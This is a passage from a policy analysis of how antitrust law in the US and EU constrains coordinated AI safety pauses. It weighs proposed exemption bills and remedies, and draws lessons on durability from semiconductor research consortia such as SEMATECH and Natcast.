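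1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the capability and find ways to make it less dangerous.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how firmly developers commit themselves to the third step.

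| Version | What binds the developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each decides alone |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pause | Moderate to high |
| Pausing agreement | Promises to one another | High, with a real chance of per se illegality |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Low, because the companies are obeying the law |

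The mutual auditor is easier to defend than a direct agreement because the developers don't have to negotiate with each other. But one company's failed test would stop another company's work, and each company would sign expecting the others to sign too. A court could treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among the developers, arranged through the auditor.

For a pause to be credible, developers would want written triggers, proof that the others had stopped and a penalty for cheating. A plaintiff could use these terms as evidence because, as Felstead points out, they establish an agreement among competitors. A voluntary pause avoids this problem by leaving them out, but without assurance that rivals would stop, a developer that fears losing its lead would have little reason to join.

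Agreeing to delay a release, even for a short and limited period, could carry antitrust risk. Just Security gives the example of companies that want to let the US government test new models for longer than the 30 days in a recent executive order. Each may worry that it would lose customers if it alone waited 90 days. If they agree to wait together, they remove that worry by restraining competition. The government could reduce the antitrust risk by asking each company separately to wait and letting each give its own answer, but then no company would be bound to wait.

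A court might not apply the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games, because a sports league cannot exist without some cooperation among its teams. The Court still found the limit unlawful. AI developers can sell models without cooperating, which makes their case for lenient treatment weaker than the colleges' was.

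### Whether safety can justify a pause

If the rule of reason applied, developers would next have to persuade a court to count safety as a benefit. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethical code barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was bad.

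The best counterargument, which Felstead presents, is that the worst risks from AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A client who hires a cheap engineer can ask about quality and accept or refuse the risk, although people who later use the building cannot. If an AI model helps someone release a virus, most victims will have had no dealings with the model's developer. Competition for customers does little to protect them, so a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that began only after a failed test and that outsiders monitored.

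A pause could also be narrower than the engineers' rule, which covered simple jobs as well as dangerous ones, and sophisticated clients as well as inexperienced ones. It could apply only to models with a particular dangerous capability, without restricting prices, existing products or other research. That would help the developers answer the argument that they could have protected the public with less harm to competition.

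A judge persuaded by these arguments that AI developers deserve different treatment from engineers might still lack the authority to grant it. The Supreme Court reasoned in 1978 that it was up to Congress to decide when competition is too dangerous. It took a similar view in 1990, when it ruled against a group of lawyers who had refused to take poor defendants' cases until the city raised their fees. The boycott was illegal even though better pay might well have led to better representation. Developers that relied on these arguments would be asking a court to narrow an established precedent, and they would face triple damages if they lost.

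### Where European law draws the line

EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it allows some that promote technical progress, provided customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. A regulation exempts many joint research agreements in advance if the partners' combined market share is small enough, though the leading AI developers together might exceed the limit. Agreements generally lose this exemption if they limit the partners' output or restrict their research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the joint work ends.

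The European Commission has already punished an agreement to hold back a technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had discussed the equipment at regular technical meetings. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

A pause that satisfied American courts could therefore still be challenged under European antitrust law. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top antitrust official also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies.

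### The missing guidelines

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published general guidelines for companies on collaborating with competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that the document relied on outdated policy statements and had not kept up with the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

In 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to cover AI safety and security specifically. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that the damage from unclear law is hard to see because it consists mostly of collaborations that companies narrow, delay or never start. That is plausible, but such damage is also almost impossible to measure. By August the agencies had issued no guidance on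 AI security.

Bringing back the old guidelines would be of limited help. Their safety zone for joint research applied only if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. A consortium of two frontier developers might meet that test, but a safety agreement needs all the leading developers, which would leave too few outside the consortium.

### An exemption for agreed delays

In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta proposed an antitrust exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). In July four members of Congress, including Latta, two from each party, introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Both would let companies share information about serious AI risks, such as help with weapons, theft by hostile governments, or a loss of human control. Both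 also cover delays, but the July bill goes further.

| | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for delays | Companies may exchange information and help in order to coordinate strategies for delay | Companies may make agreements to delay or limit AI |
| Who must receive notice beforehand | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
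| When protection fails | Either agency determines that the companies are acting in bad faith or are unreasonably harming competition | The companies cannot prove good faith and a safety purpose; the government can also get an injunction if it shows that the delay would probably increase overall risk |

The July bill would put a heavy burden on the companies, which would have to prove that they acted for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving another purpose. A plaintiff would cite any extra profit from the slowdown as evidence of another purpose, and committing that money to safety research would help the companies answer that argument.

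The bill's rules are much looser before a delay begins. Companies must send the government a notice describing the risk and the proposed limit, but they don't need approval and could stop work the same day. The bill sets no end date for a delay. The government would have to keep the notice secret, so AI developers could get protection for a joint delay without telling their customers, whereas chip consortia had to give public notice to get protection for joint research.

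The bill also leaves a gap on boycotts. It excludes boycotts, price fixing and market division only in the part on sharing information. The part on delays covers agreements to limit AI training without specifying whose training, so cloud companies could argue that it lets them jointly refuse compute to a developer they consider reckless. A court might reject that reading, but Congress could avoid the dispute by applying those exclusions to both parts.

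Supporters compare the bill to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not block companies from warning each other about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, and 20 months later Congress passed the act, which included an antitrust exemption. An article in Just Security makes this comparison in detail. It was written by people who drafted an earlier version of the AI proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the bill's sponsors. The precedent supports the part of the bill on sharing information better than the part on delays, because receiving a warning about a cyberattack doesn't restrict what a company can sell.

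### The dispute over motives

The defence bill offered a faster route, because Congress passes one every year. Senators had secured a narrow AI exemption in it earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The effort drew more attention in September, when the heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that were asking for more safety regulation and for permission to agree on limits at the same time. The two requests are compatible, since a company that fears an early disaster may want to act before Congress writes rules. But an exemption would give the leading developers much more power than regulation would, because they could write their own rules instead of following ones that regulators wrote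 for every developer.

The companies also approached regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their lead from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. Enforcers have not rejected every form of cooperation, though. One senior American official said they needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem.

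For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One feared that industries would use safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards, as they had before. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might prevent courts and agencies from accepting any loss of competition in exchange for safety. The Chamber published selected answers without a vote count, so the poll doesn't show how many experts held each view.

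The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported on December 3 that members of Congress were still weighing new chip controls for the defence bill. The bill had therefore not yet created an antitrust exemption, and the developers discussing limits on capability could not count on one.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, and claimed the slowdown could harm paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

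The plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement. Companies may lawfully do the same thing at the same time if each decides for itself, and they may jointly ask the government for a new law. Amodei's public call for a slowdown and the quick public endorsements by Altman and Musk could help to show an agreement if the companies then changed their plans together, but endorsing a proposal is not a promise to carry it out. The talks among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic might matter more if anyone discussed release dates or training runs.

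Subscribers would also have to show what they lost. In a price-fixing case, economists can compare the price customers paid with an estimate of the price under competition. Here they would have to estimate how good a model would have been, and when it would have arrived, if the companies had not agreed. Internal schedules could help. If they showed that a developer moved a release from October to March after speaking to a competitor, the plaintiffs could argue that the model would have arrived in October without the agreement.

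Even a weak case could discourage cooperation. Defendants may have to hand over years of internal messages, and a developer's lawyers may advise it to avoid meetings that would be legal.

### Choosing a remedy

Informal support from the White House would not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1940 oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved the programme. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because only Congress could authorise the programme. The White House Accord, under which AI companies meet regularly to set standards, gives them no immunity for anything else they agree at those meetings.

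Developers have four more formal options.

| Remedy | Protection against the federal government | Protection against private suits | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Some, until the agencies change them | Little | Safety tests and exchanges of warnings |
| Business review letter | Some, for the plan described | Little | A research pool or a standards body |
| Exemption | Strong, within its terms | Strong, within its terms | Urgent cooperation and perhaps short pauses |
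| Statutory duty to stop | Full, for doing what the law requires | Full, for doing what the law requires | Limits that have to bind every developer |

Guidelines could settle many ordinary questions, such as whether researchers at two companies may discuss a new way around their models' safeguards. The agencies could also say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, as Felstead suggests. But guidelines do not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

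In a business review letter, the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. ProMarket warns that a defensive AI coalition could become a front for a cartel, and recommends this process as a safeguard. Just Security objects that it often takes months. But early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the department promised answers on emergency projects within a week, and it quickly cleared a plan by medical distributors to get protective equipment to hospitals. That plan was meant to increase supply, though, and a plan to reduce output would be harder to approve.

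Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The chip consortia's experience supports this for joint tests and pooled research. SEMATECH never tried to restrict output, so it did not need permission to do so, and a safety consortium could do much under the same law.

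A pause needs more legal protection. Felstead suggests amending the NCRPA to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, through a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. The July bill has none of these three features in full. Congress could add them by requiring a public summary of each delay, prior approval except in an emergency, and an end date that companies could extend only by showing that the danger remained. A 90-day limit would give developers time to investigate a failed test without letting them hold back a technology for years with a single notice.

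A statutory duty to stop would remove most of the antitrust problem, because a company that stops when the law requires it to has not conspired with anyone. It would also bind developers that would never have signed an agreement. Felstead considers it the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Congress would have to choose the thresholds or let a regulator choose them, and they could easily be set too low or too high. The duty would cover only what the statute specified, so developers that privately agreed to stop earlier would face the same antitrust risk as before.

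## How long the consortia lasted and why they ended

SEMATECH lasted about 28 years, while Natcast, the non-profit behind its intended successor, lasted less than two, although the government had promised it several times as much money. SEMATECH could continue without the government because its members paid enough of its costs. Natcast depended on a single government department. AI developers could fund a research consortium the way SEMATECH's members did. An agreement to limit AI development would be more fragile, because it could fail as soon as one important developer left.

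### Who left SEMATECH

LSI Logic and Micron left SEMATECH in 1992. They objected to its shift to supporting equipment suppliers, because their dues now helped pay for machines that their competitors could also buy. Harris left in 1993. It mostly made analogue, power and military chips, which depended less on the fine digital patterns SEMATECH was working on.

The departures did little damage. All three companies were among the smaller members, and because dues rose with sales, theirs had made up only a small part of the budget.

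Losing federal funding was a bigger test. Congress had planned to support SEMATECH for five years and then added four more. Ham and colleagues put the total at roughly $850 million from the government and slightly more from members. In 1994 the board decided to stop taking federal money after 1996, because the industry had recovered and Congress was losing interest in such subsidies. The consortium had two years to prepare and cut its costs. Because its members also paid more, its yearly budget fell by only a fifth, even though the government had provided half of it.

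Foreign companies also began to pay, but some soon left. Samsung and LG quit SEMATECH's project on 300-millimetre wafers at the end of 1997, citing the Asian financial crisis. But the project cost each member only about $2 million a year, and Samsung kept sending engineers to a similar project in Japan, so money was probably not its only reason. In 1998 five other European and Asian companies joined a broader programme, International SEMATECH. Japanese companies were still missing, and Ham and colleagues thought admitting them might have been politically impossible. Panasonic and Renesas joined in the following decade, when Japan was no longer the threat that had united the founders.

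In 2002 SEMATECH agreed to open a second research site in Albany, New York, and it began moving its headquarters there in 2007. New York State offered it large subsidies and a modern research plant. IBM and its partners already worked at the same site under their own agreement with the state, so a chipmaker could do research in Albany without joining SEMATECH.

Intel and Samsung, by then two of SEMATECH's largest members, left around 2015. Like the roadmap, it had less to offer companies that could now deal directly with their suppliers. The Albany research college eventually absorbed SEMATECH, according to CSIS. The machines and many of the engineers stayed where they were, and the chip industry carried on much as before.

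### Japan's fixed terms

Japanese consortia usually had an end date from the start. The VLSI project's joint laboratory and government subsidy ended in 1980 as planned, but its members continued some of the work with their own money until 1986. Their average yearly budget fell from $70 million to $40 million.

During the 1980s the companies became rich enough to turn the trade ministry down. The ministry sponsored two ambitious projects, one on supercomputers and one on a "fifth generation" of computers, but the companies resisted, the budgets stayed small, and the results disappointed.

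By the mid-1990s the companies were losing the memory business to South Korea and Taiwan and had made little progress in microprocessors, so they became interested in consortia again. In 1996 the ten largest set up Selete, a consortium to test and develop equipment for 300-millimetre wafers, and committed about $280 million to it over five years. The ministry paid for a parallel programme of more advanced research, called ASET. The two were legally separate, but ASET rented space in Selete's clean room and in 1997 gave Selete the results of a lithography project to develop further.

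Selete ran its own clean room with about 150 staff, while the American-led project had 68 and left most development costs to suppliers. When the chip market slumped in 1997, companies postponed the move to the new wafers, and Selete's members were left paying for a clean room that nobody needed yet.

New projects followed in 2001, some funded by companies and some by the government. By the time Selete closed in 2011, several of its members had merged their chip businesses or stopped making the most advanced chips. Fixed terms had let companies change plans or leave without a dispute, but renewing a consortium could not make its members competitive. Japan's next big attempt was Rapidus, a heavily subsidised company founded in 2022 that intends to make and sell chips itself.

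### The rise and closure of Natcast

In the legislation behind the CHIPS Act, Congress told the Commerce Department to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a consortium of companies and government bodies that would do research, build prototypes and train workers. The Biden administration wanted the centre to last for decades, as imec has. People who had overseen the plan said an independent operator was partly meant to protect long-term research from yearly arguments over government funding (Zhang 2025, *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*).

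The department chose a selection committee, the committee chose trustees, and in October 2023 the trustees incorporated the operator that became Natcast. In a letter to members, Natcast (2025) reported that 200 organisations had joined the centre in 11 months. It planned three research facilities. The one in Albany, at the complex where SEMATECH had ended up, gave members access to EUV lithography and began operating on July 1, 2025, according to Natcast.

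Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Natcast and the department signed a ten-year agreement worth up to $7.4 billion. It required the department to pay every year and whenever Natcast reached a milestone, and it limited the government's grounds for ending the deal. But Natcast still needed the department's approval for major projects. Zhang's sources said the department's new leaders withheld approvals from the start, which stopped much of Natcast's work months before the agreement was cancelled.

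On August 25, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Natcast that the agreement was void. Its terms were meant, roughly, to constrain later administrations, and Lutnick (2025) objected that they tied "future administrations' hands". In a Department of Commerce press release, he also called Natcast a "semiconductor slush fund" and said it had enriched Biden loyalists.

The legal argument came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) reasons in four steps:

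1. Under a law of 1945, an agency may establish a corporation "to act as an agency" only if Congress has specifically authorised it. Congress wanted to stop agencies from spending public money through corporations that it could not oversee.
2. Congress told the Commerce Department to create a consortium but never mentioned a corporation. Elsewhere in the CHIPS legislation it expressly told the Energy Department to set up a non-profit foundation.
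3. The department had in effect established Natcast, although private trustees signed the papers. It picked the people who picked the trustees, and it gave the trustees a 249-page guidebook with draft bylaws and legal advice.
4. Natcast acted as an agency, judging by its origin, its purpose, its funding and the government's control over it.

The third step is open to dispute. The same office had earlier advised informally that the plan was lawful, but warned that the question was close. It had relied on its own 2006 opinion about a lumber settlement, in which officials would choose the people who chose a foundation's directors. The office now said it had given that opinion too much weight. The new opinion was advice from the government's own lawyers, so a court might have disagreed with it.

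The opinion also points to a dilemma for any similar body. Keeping significant control of Natcast might have led the department to break the 1945 law in another way, but keeping too little might have handed public power to a private group, which the Constitution limits. Congress could have avoided the dispute by authorising Natcast in the statute. SEMATECH's founders avoided a similar one by setting up their consortium themselves before receiving any federal money.

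Natcast had drawn only about $50 million when the department acted, so the government still held nearly all the money. Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reported that the department could not recover $64.1 million in costs, such as leases, and estimated that the change had wasted at least two years of planning.

In April 2026 the department issued a charter under which it will run the centre itself. The law requires it to involve the Defense and Energy Departments and the National Science Foundation, but by May it had not begun discussing the new plan with any of them. GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and the department agreed to its recommendation to write one.

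Meanwhile the department has been giving the research money to individual companies, often in return for shares. By July it had made three awards worth $900 million and promised about $2 billion more for quantum computing. In October it signed letters of intent for up to $389 million with four companies that make chips for energy systems (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies*, 2026). Some of this research may turn out well, but funding companies individually does not give competitors a place to work together.

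Companies may also be slower to join next time. A former Commerce Department official told Zhang that after investing years in the centre, "a lot of people are just going to decide not to engage".

Before the closure, *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (Helwig and Ebrahimi) had urged Congress to pay for another five years after 2027, noting that imec received more than half of its money from the Flemish government for its first decade. A second grant would not have saved Natcast, because the department refused to hand over the money Congress had already provided.

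### Four explanations for survival

Consortia might last because their members face a common rival, because they need the same things, because outsiders cannot get the benefits, or because no single funder can shut them down. The table compares seven cases on these points. The entries are judgements, and readers could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Arrangement | Lasted | Shared outside rival | Similar needs | Benefits for members only | Could survive losing its largest funder |
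|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Memories | 7 months | Japan | No | Few | No |
| Natcast | Under 2 years | China | No | Some, mostly planned | No |
| VLSI project's joint laboratory | 4 years | IBM | Yes | Some | Yes, on a smaller budget |
| 450-millimetre consortium | About 5 years | None | No | Some | No |
| Selete | 15 years | South Korea, Taiwan and the US | At first | Some | Unclear |
| SEMATECH | About 28 years | Japan, until the early 1990s | Partly | Some | Yes in 1996, but not by 2015 |
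| imec | 42 years so far | None in particular | No | Many | Yes, but not in its early years |

A common rival helps explain why consortia begin. Ham and colleagues noticed that the VLSI project, SEMATECH and Selete all started when a country's chipmakers were all in difficulty. But US Memories faced the same Japanese competitors as SEMATECH and collapsed within months, while SEMATECH continued for two decades after the Japanese threat had faded.

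Whether members are similar in size does not seem to matter much. NEC's sales of integrated circuits were nearly six times Sony's when they joined Selete. In the American-led wafer project, TSMC, the smallest member, stayed, while Samsung, nearly six times as large, left. The early departures from SEMATECH suggest that having similar needs matters more. The main exception is imec, whose hundreds of partners want very different things. It can serve them all because each company pays only for the programmes it chooses.

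SEMATECH is the best evidence that a consortium can last without keeping its benefits to itself. From 1991 its suppliers could sell new machines to outsiders without a delay, yet most members stayed for many more years. Members could still influence what suppliers developed, compare their factories and meet each other's engineers, which a company could not do just by buying the machines. Natcast's EUV centre offered smaller companies and universities something they could hardly have got elsewhere, but that gave them no power to keep it open.

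Secure funding best explains why SEMATECH outlasted Natcast. Both lost their largest source of money, but SEMATECH's members were already paying half its costs and had two years' warning. Funding explains less about US Memories and Selete, neither of which depended on a government. US Memories could not persuade enough companies to invest, and Selete closed after its members had less use for it.

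Seven cases are too few to settle why consortia last or end. They best fit the view that members keep paying while they need something they cannot easily get alone, and that broad funding lets a consortium survive when some members stop paying. A written funding guarantee adds little protection if the funder can find a way to declare it void.

A consortium can also last by asking very little of its members. CSIS credits SEMATECH's survival partly to industry leadership, because members could change the programme when it stopped suiting them. Helwig and Ebrahimi thought the same reliance on industry and consensus made the technology centre too cautious. Both may be right, because a programme that no member objects to is easy to sustain but may achieve little.

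### The Frontier Model Forum since 2023

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety research and practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research, about as much as SEMATECH spent in three weeks. The members reached an information-sharing agreement in 2025.

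The Forum has lasted through more than three years of fierce competition, which shows that AI developers can keep a modest arrangement going. But membership costs them little and does not require them to delay a model or accept a competitor's judgement of its safety. SEMATECH's members paid far more and lent hundreds of engineers, so their decision to stay was better evidence of commitment.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that would be separate from the Forum. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, then modelled their own body on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. According to The Information, they hoped to launch it by early 2027.

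FINRA can discipline brokers because American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, so a broker it expels loses most of its business. A developer that left a voluntary AI authority could keep selling its models, so the authority would have to rely on bad publicity unless governments or large customers required membership.

Developers are still signing new pledges. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others agreed to ten principles for developing AI responsibly, after talks that began with an invitation from King Charles (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). These pledges are too recent to show whether developers would keep them for years if doing so seriously hurt their business.

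### Why AI developers would find it harder

A consortium of AI developers would have few members of very unequal size. In an example with invented figures, five developers share the cost of a $500 million safety programme in proportion to their computing power.

| Developer | Share | Pays at first | Pays if A leaves | Pays if A and B leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $200 million | – | – |
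| B | 25% | $125 million | $208 million | – |
| C | 20% | $100 million | $167 million | $286 million |
| D | 10% | $50 million | $83 million | $143 million |
| E | 5% | $25 million | $42 million | $71 million |

If A leaves, the others must each pay two-thirds more or cut the programme. That gives B a reason to leave too, and if B does, C's bill would be almost three times its original bill. If 14 equal members shared the same cost, one departure would raise the others' bills by less than 8 percent. SEMATECH's cap on dues also limited the effect of a departure, since no member supplied more than about 15 percent of the industry's half of the budget. AI developers could also cap dues, but they would need more members or outside money to make up the difference.

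An AI consortium's work would also go out of date faster than SEMATECH's. SEMATECH could rewrite its plan every year, and CSIS thinks it would probably have broken up if its targets had been fixed years ahead. An AI consortium might have to change its plans within months, because a new training method can make a way of monitoring models useless. It would do better to pay for researchers, computing time and a permanent testing team than for a long list of fixed projects.

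A fixed plan can hurt the companies that cooperate most, as happened with the 300-millimetre wafer. Toolmakers that spent $25 million or more developing each machine on time fared worse than those that ignored the schedule. An AI developer that rebuilt its systems to meet a new safety standard would be slower to cooperate again if its competitors then abandoned the standard.

Investors are another source of pressure. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Shareholders might hardly notice the cost of a research consortium, but they would notice a pause that delayed the next model. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors can weigh other interests against profit, but shareholders can still sell their shares.

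Governments could disrupt an AI consortium just as quickly. In November, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI developers, while a new version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set a federal minimum for AI rules. A consortium designed around one set of laws or one administration's money might have to start again after an election. Natcast's experience suggests that developers should found and fund the core of any safety consortium themselves, and use public money for work that could stop without closing the rest of the consortium.

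### When an ending would be dangerous

Most chip consortia could close without much harm. When the VLSI laboratory shut, its engineers went back to their companies with what they had learned. EUV LLC ended before its technology was ready for factories, but ASML continued developing it. A consortium for AI safety tests would also leave useful results behind, but once it closed, developers might neglect the work they had relied on it to do.

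An agreement to limit AI development would have far fewer lasting benefits than a semiconductor consortium. Its benefit comes from all developers holding back, so it would end when they stopped doing so. Developers might then race harder than before, because each could have accumulated unused training methods and a reason to distrust the others.

SEMATECH's record gives a rough idea of the risk. Three of its 14 founders left of their own accord between 1988 and 1996, a rate of a little under 3 percent a year. If each of five AI developers had a 3 percent chance of leaving every year, the chance that all five would still be in the agreement after three years would be

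0.97¹⁵ = 63 percent

SEMATECH easily survived losing three members, but a limit on AI might fail if a single developer left. The risk is probably higher than this calculation suggests, because a company that left SEMATECH lost the benefits of membership, whereas a developer that left a limit could overtake everyone who stayed.

An end date could make the overhang worse because developers might save new training methods for the day the limit expired, much as Japanese companies seem to have saved patentable ideas until their consortia closed. But a pause without an end date would be harder to defend under antitrust law. Developers could reduce the danger by relaxing the limit in small steps and having independent evaluators check the models trained under each limit before relaxing it further.

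They could also require six months' notice from any company that wanted to leave, and keep evaluators inside it until the notice period ended. That would give competitors and governments time to respond before the company trained a larger model. But a company determined to leave might shut the evaluators out, unless a law or a compute supplier could stop it.
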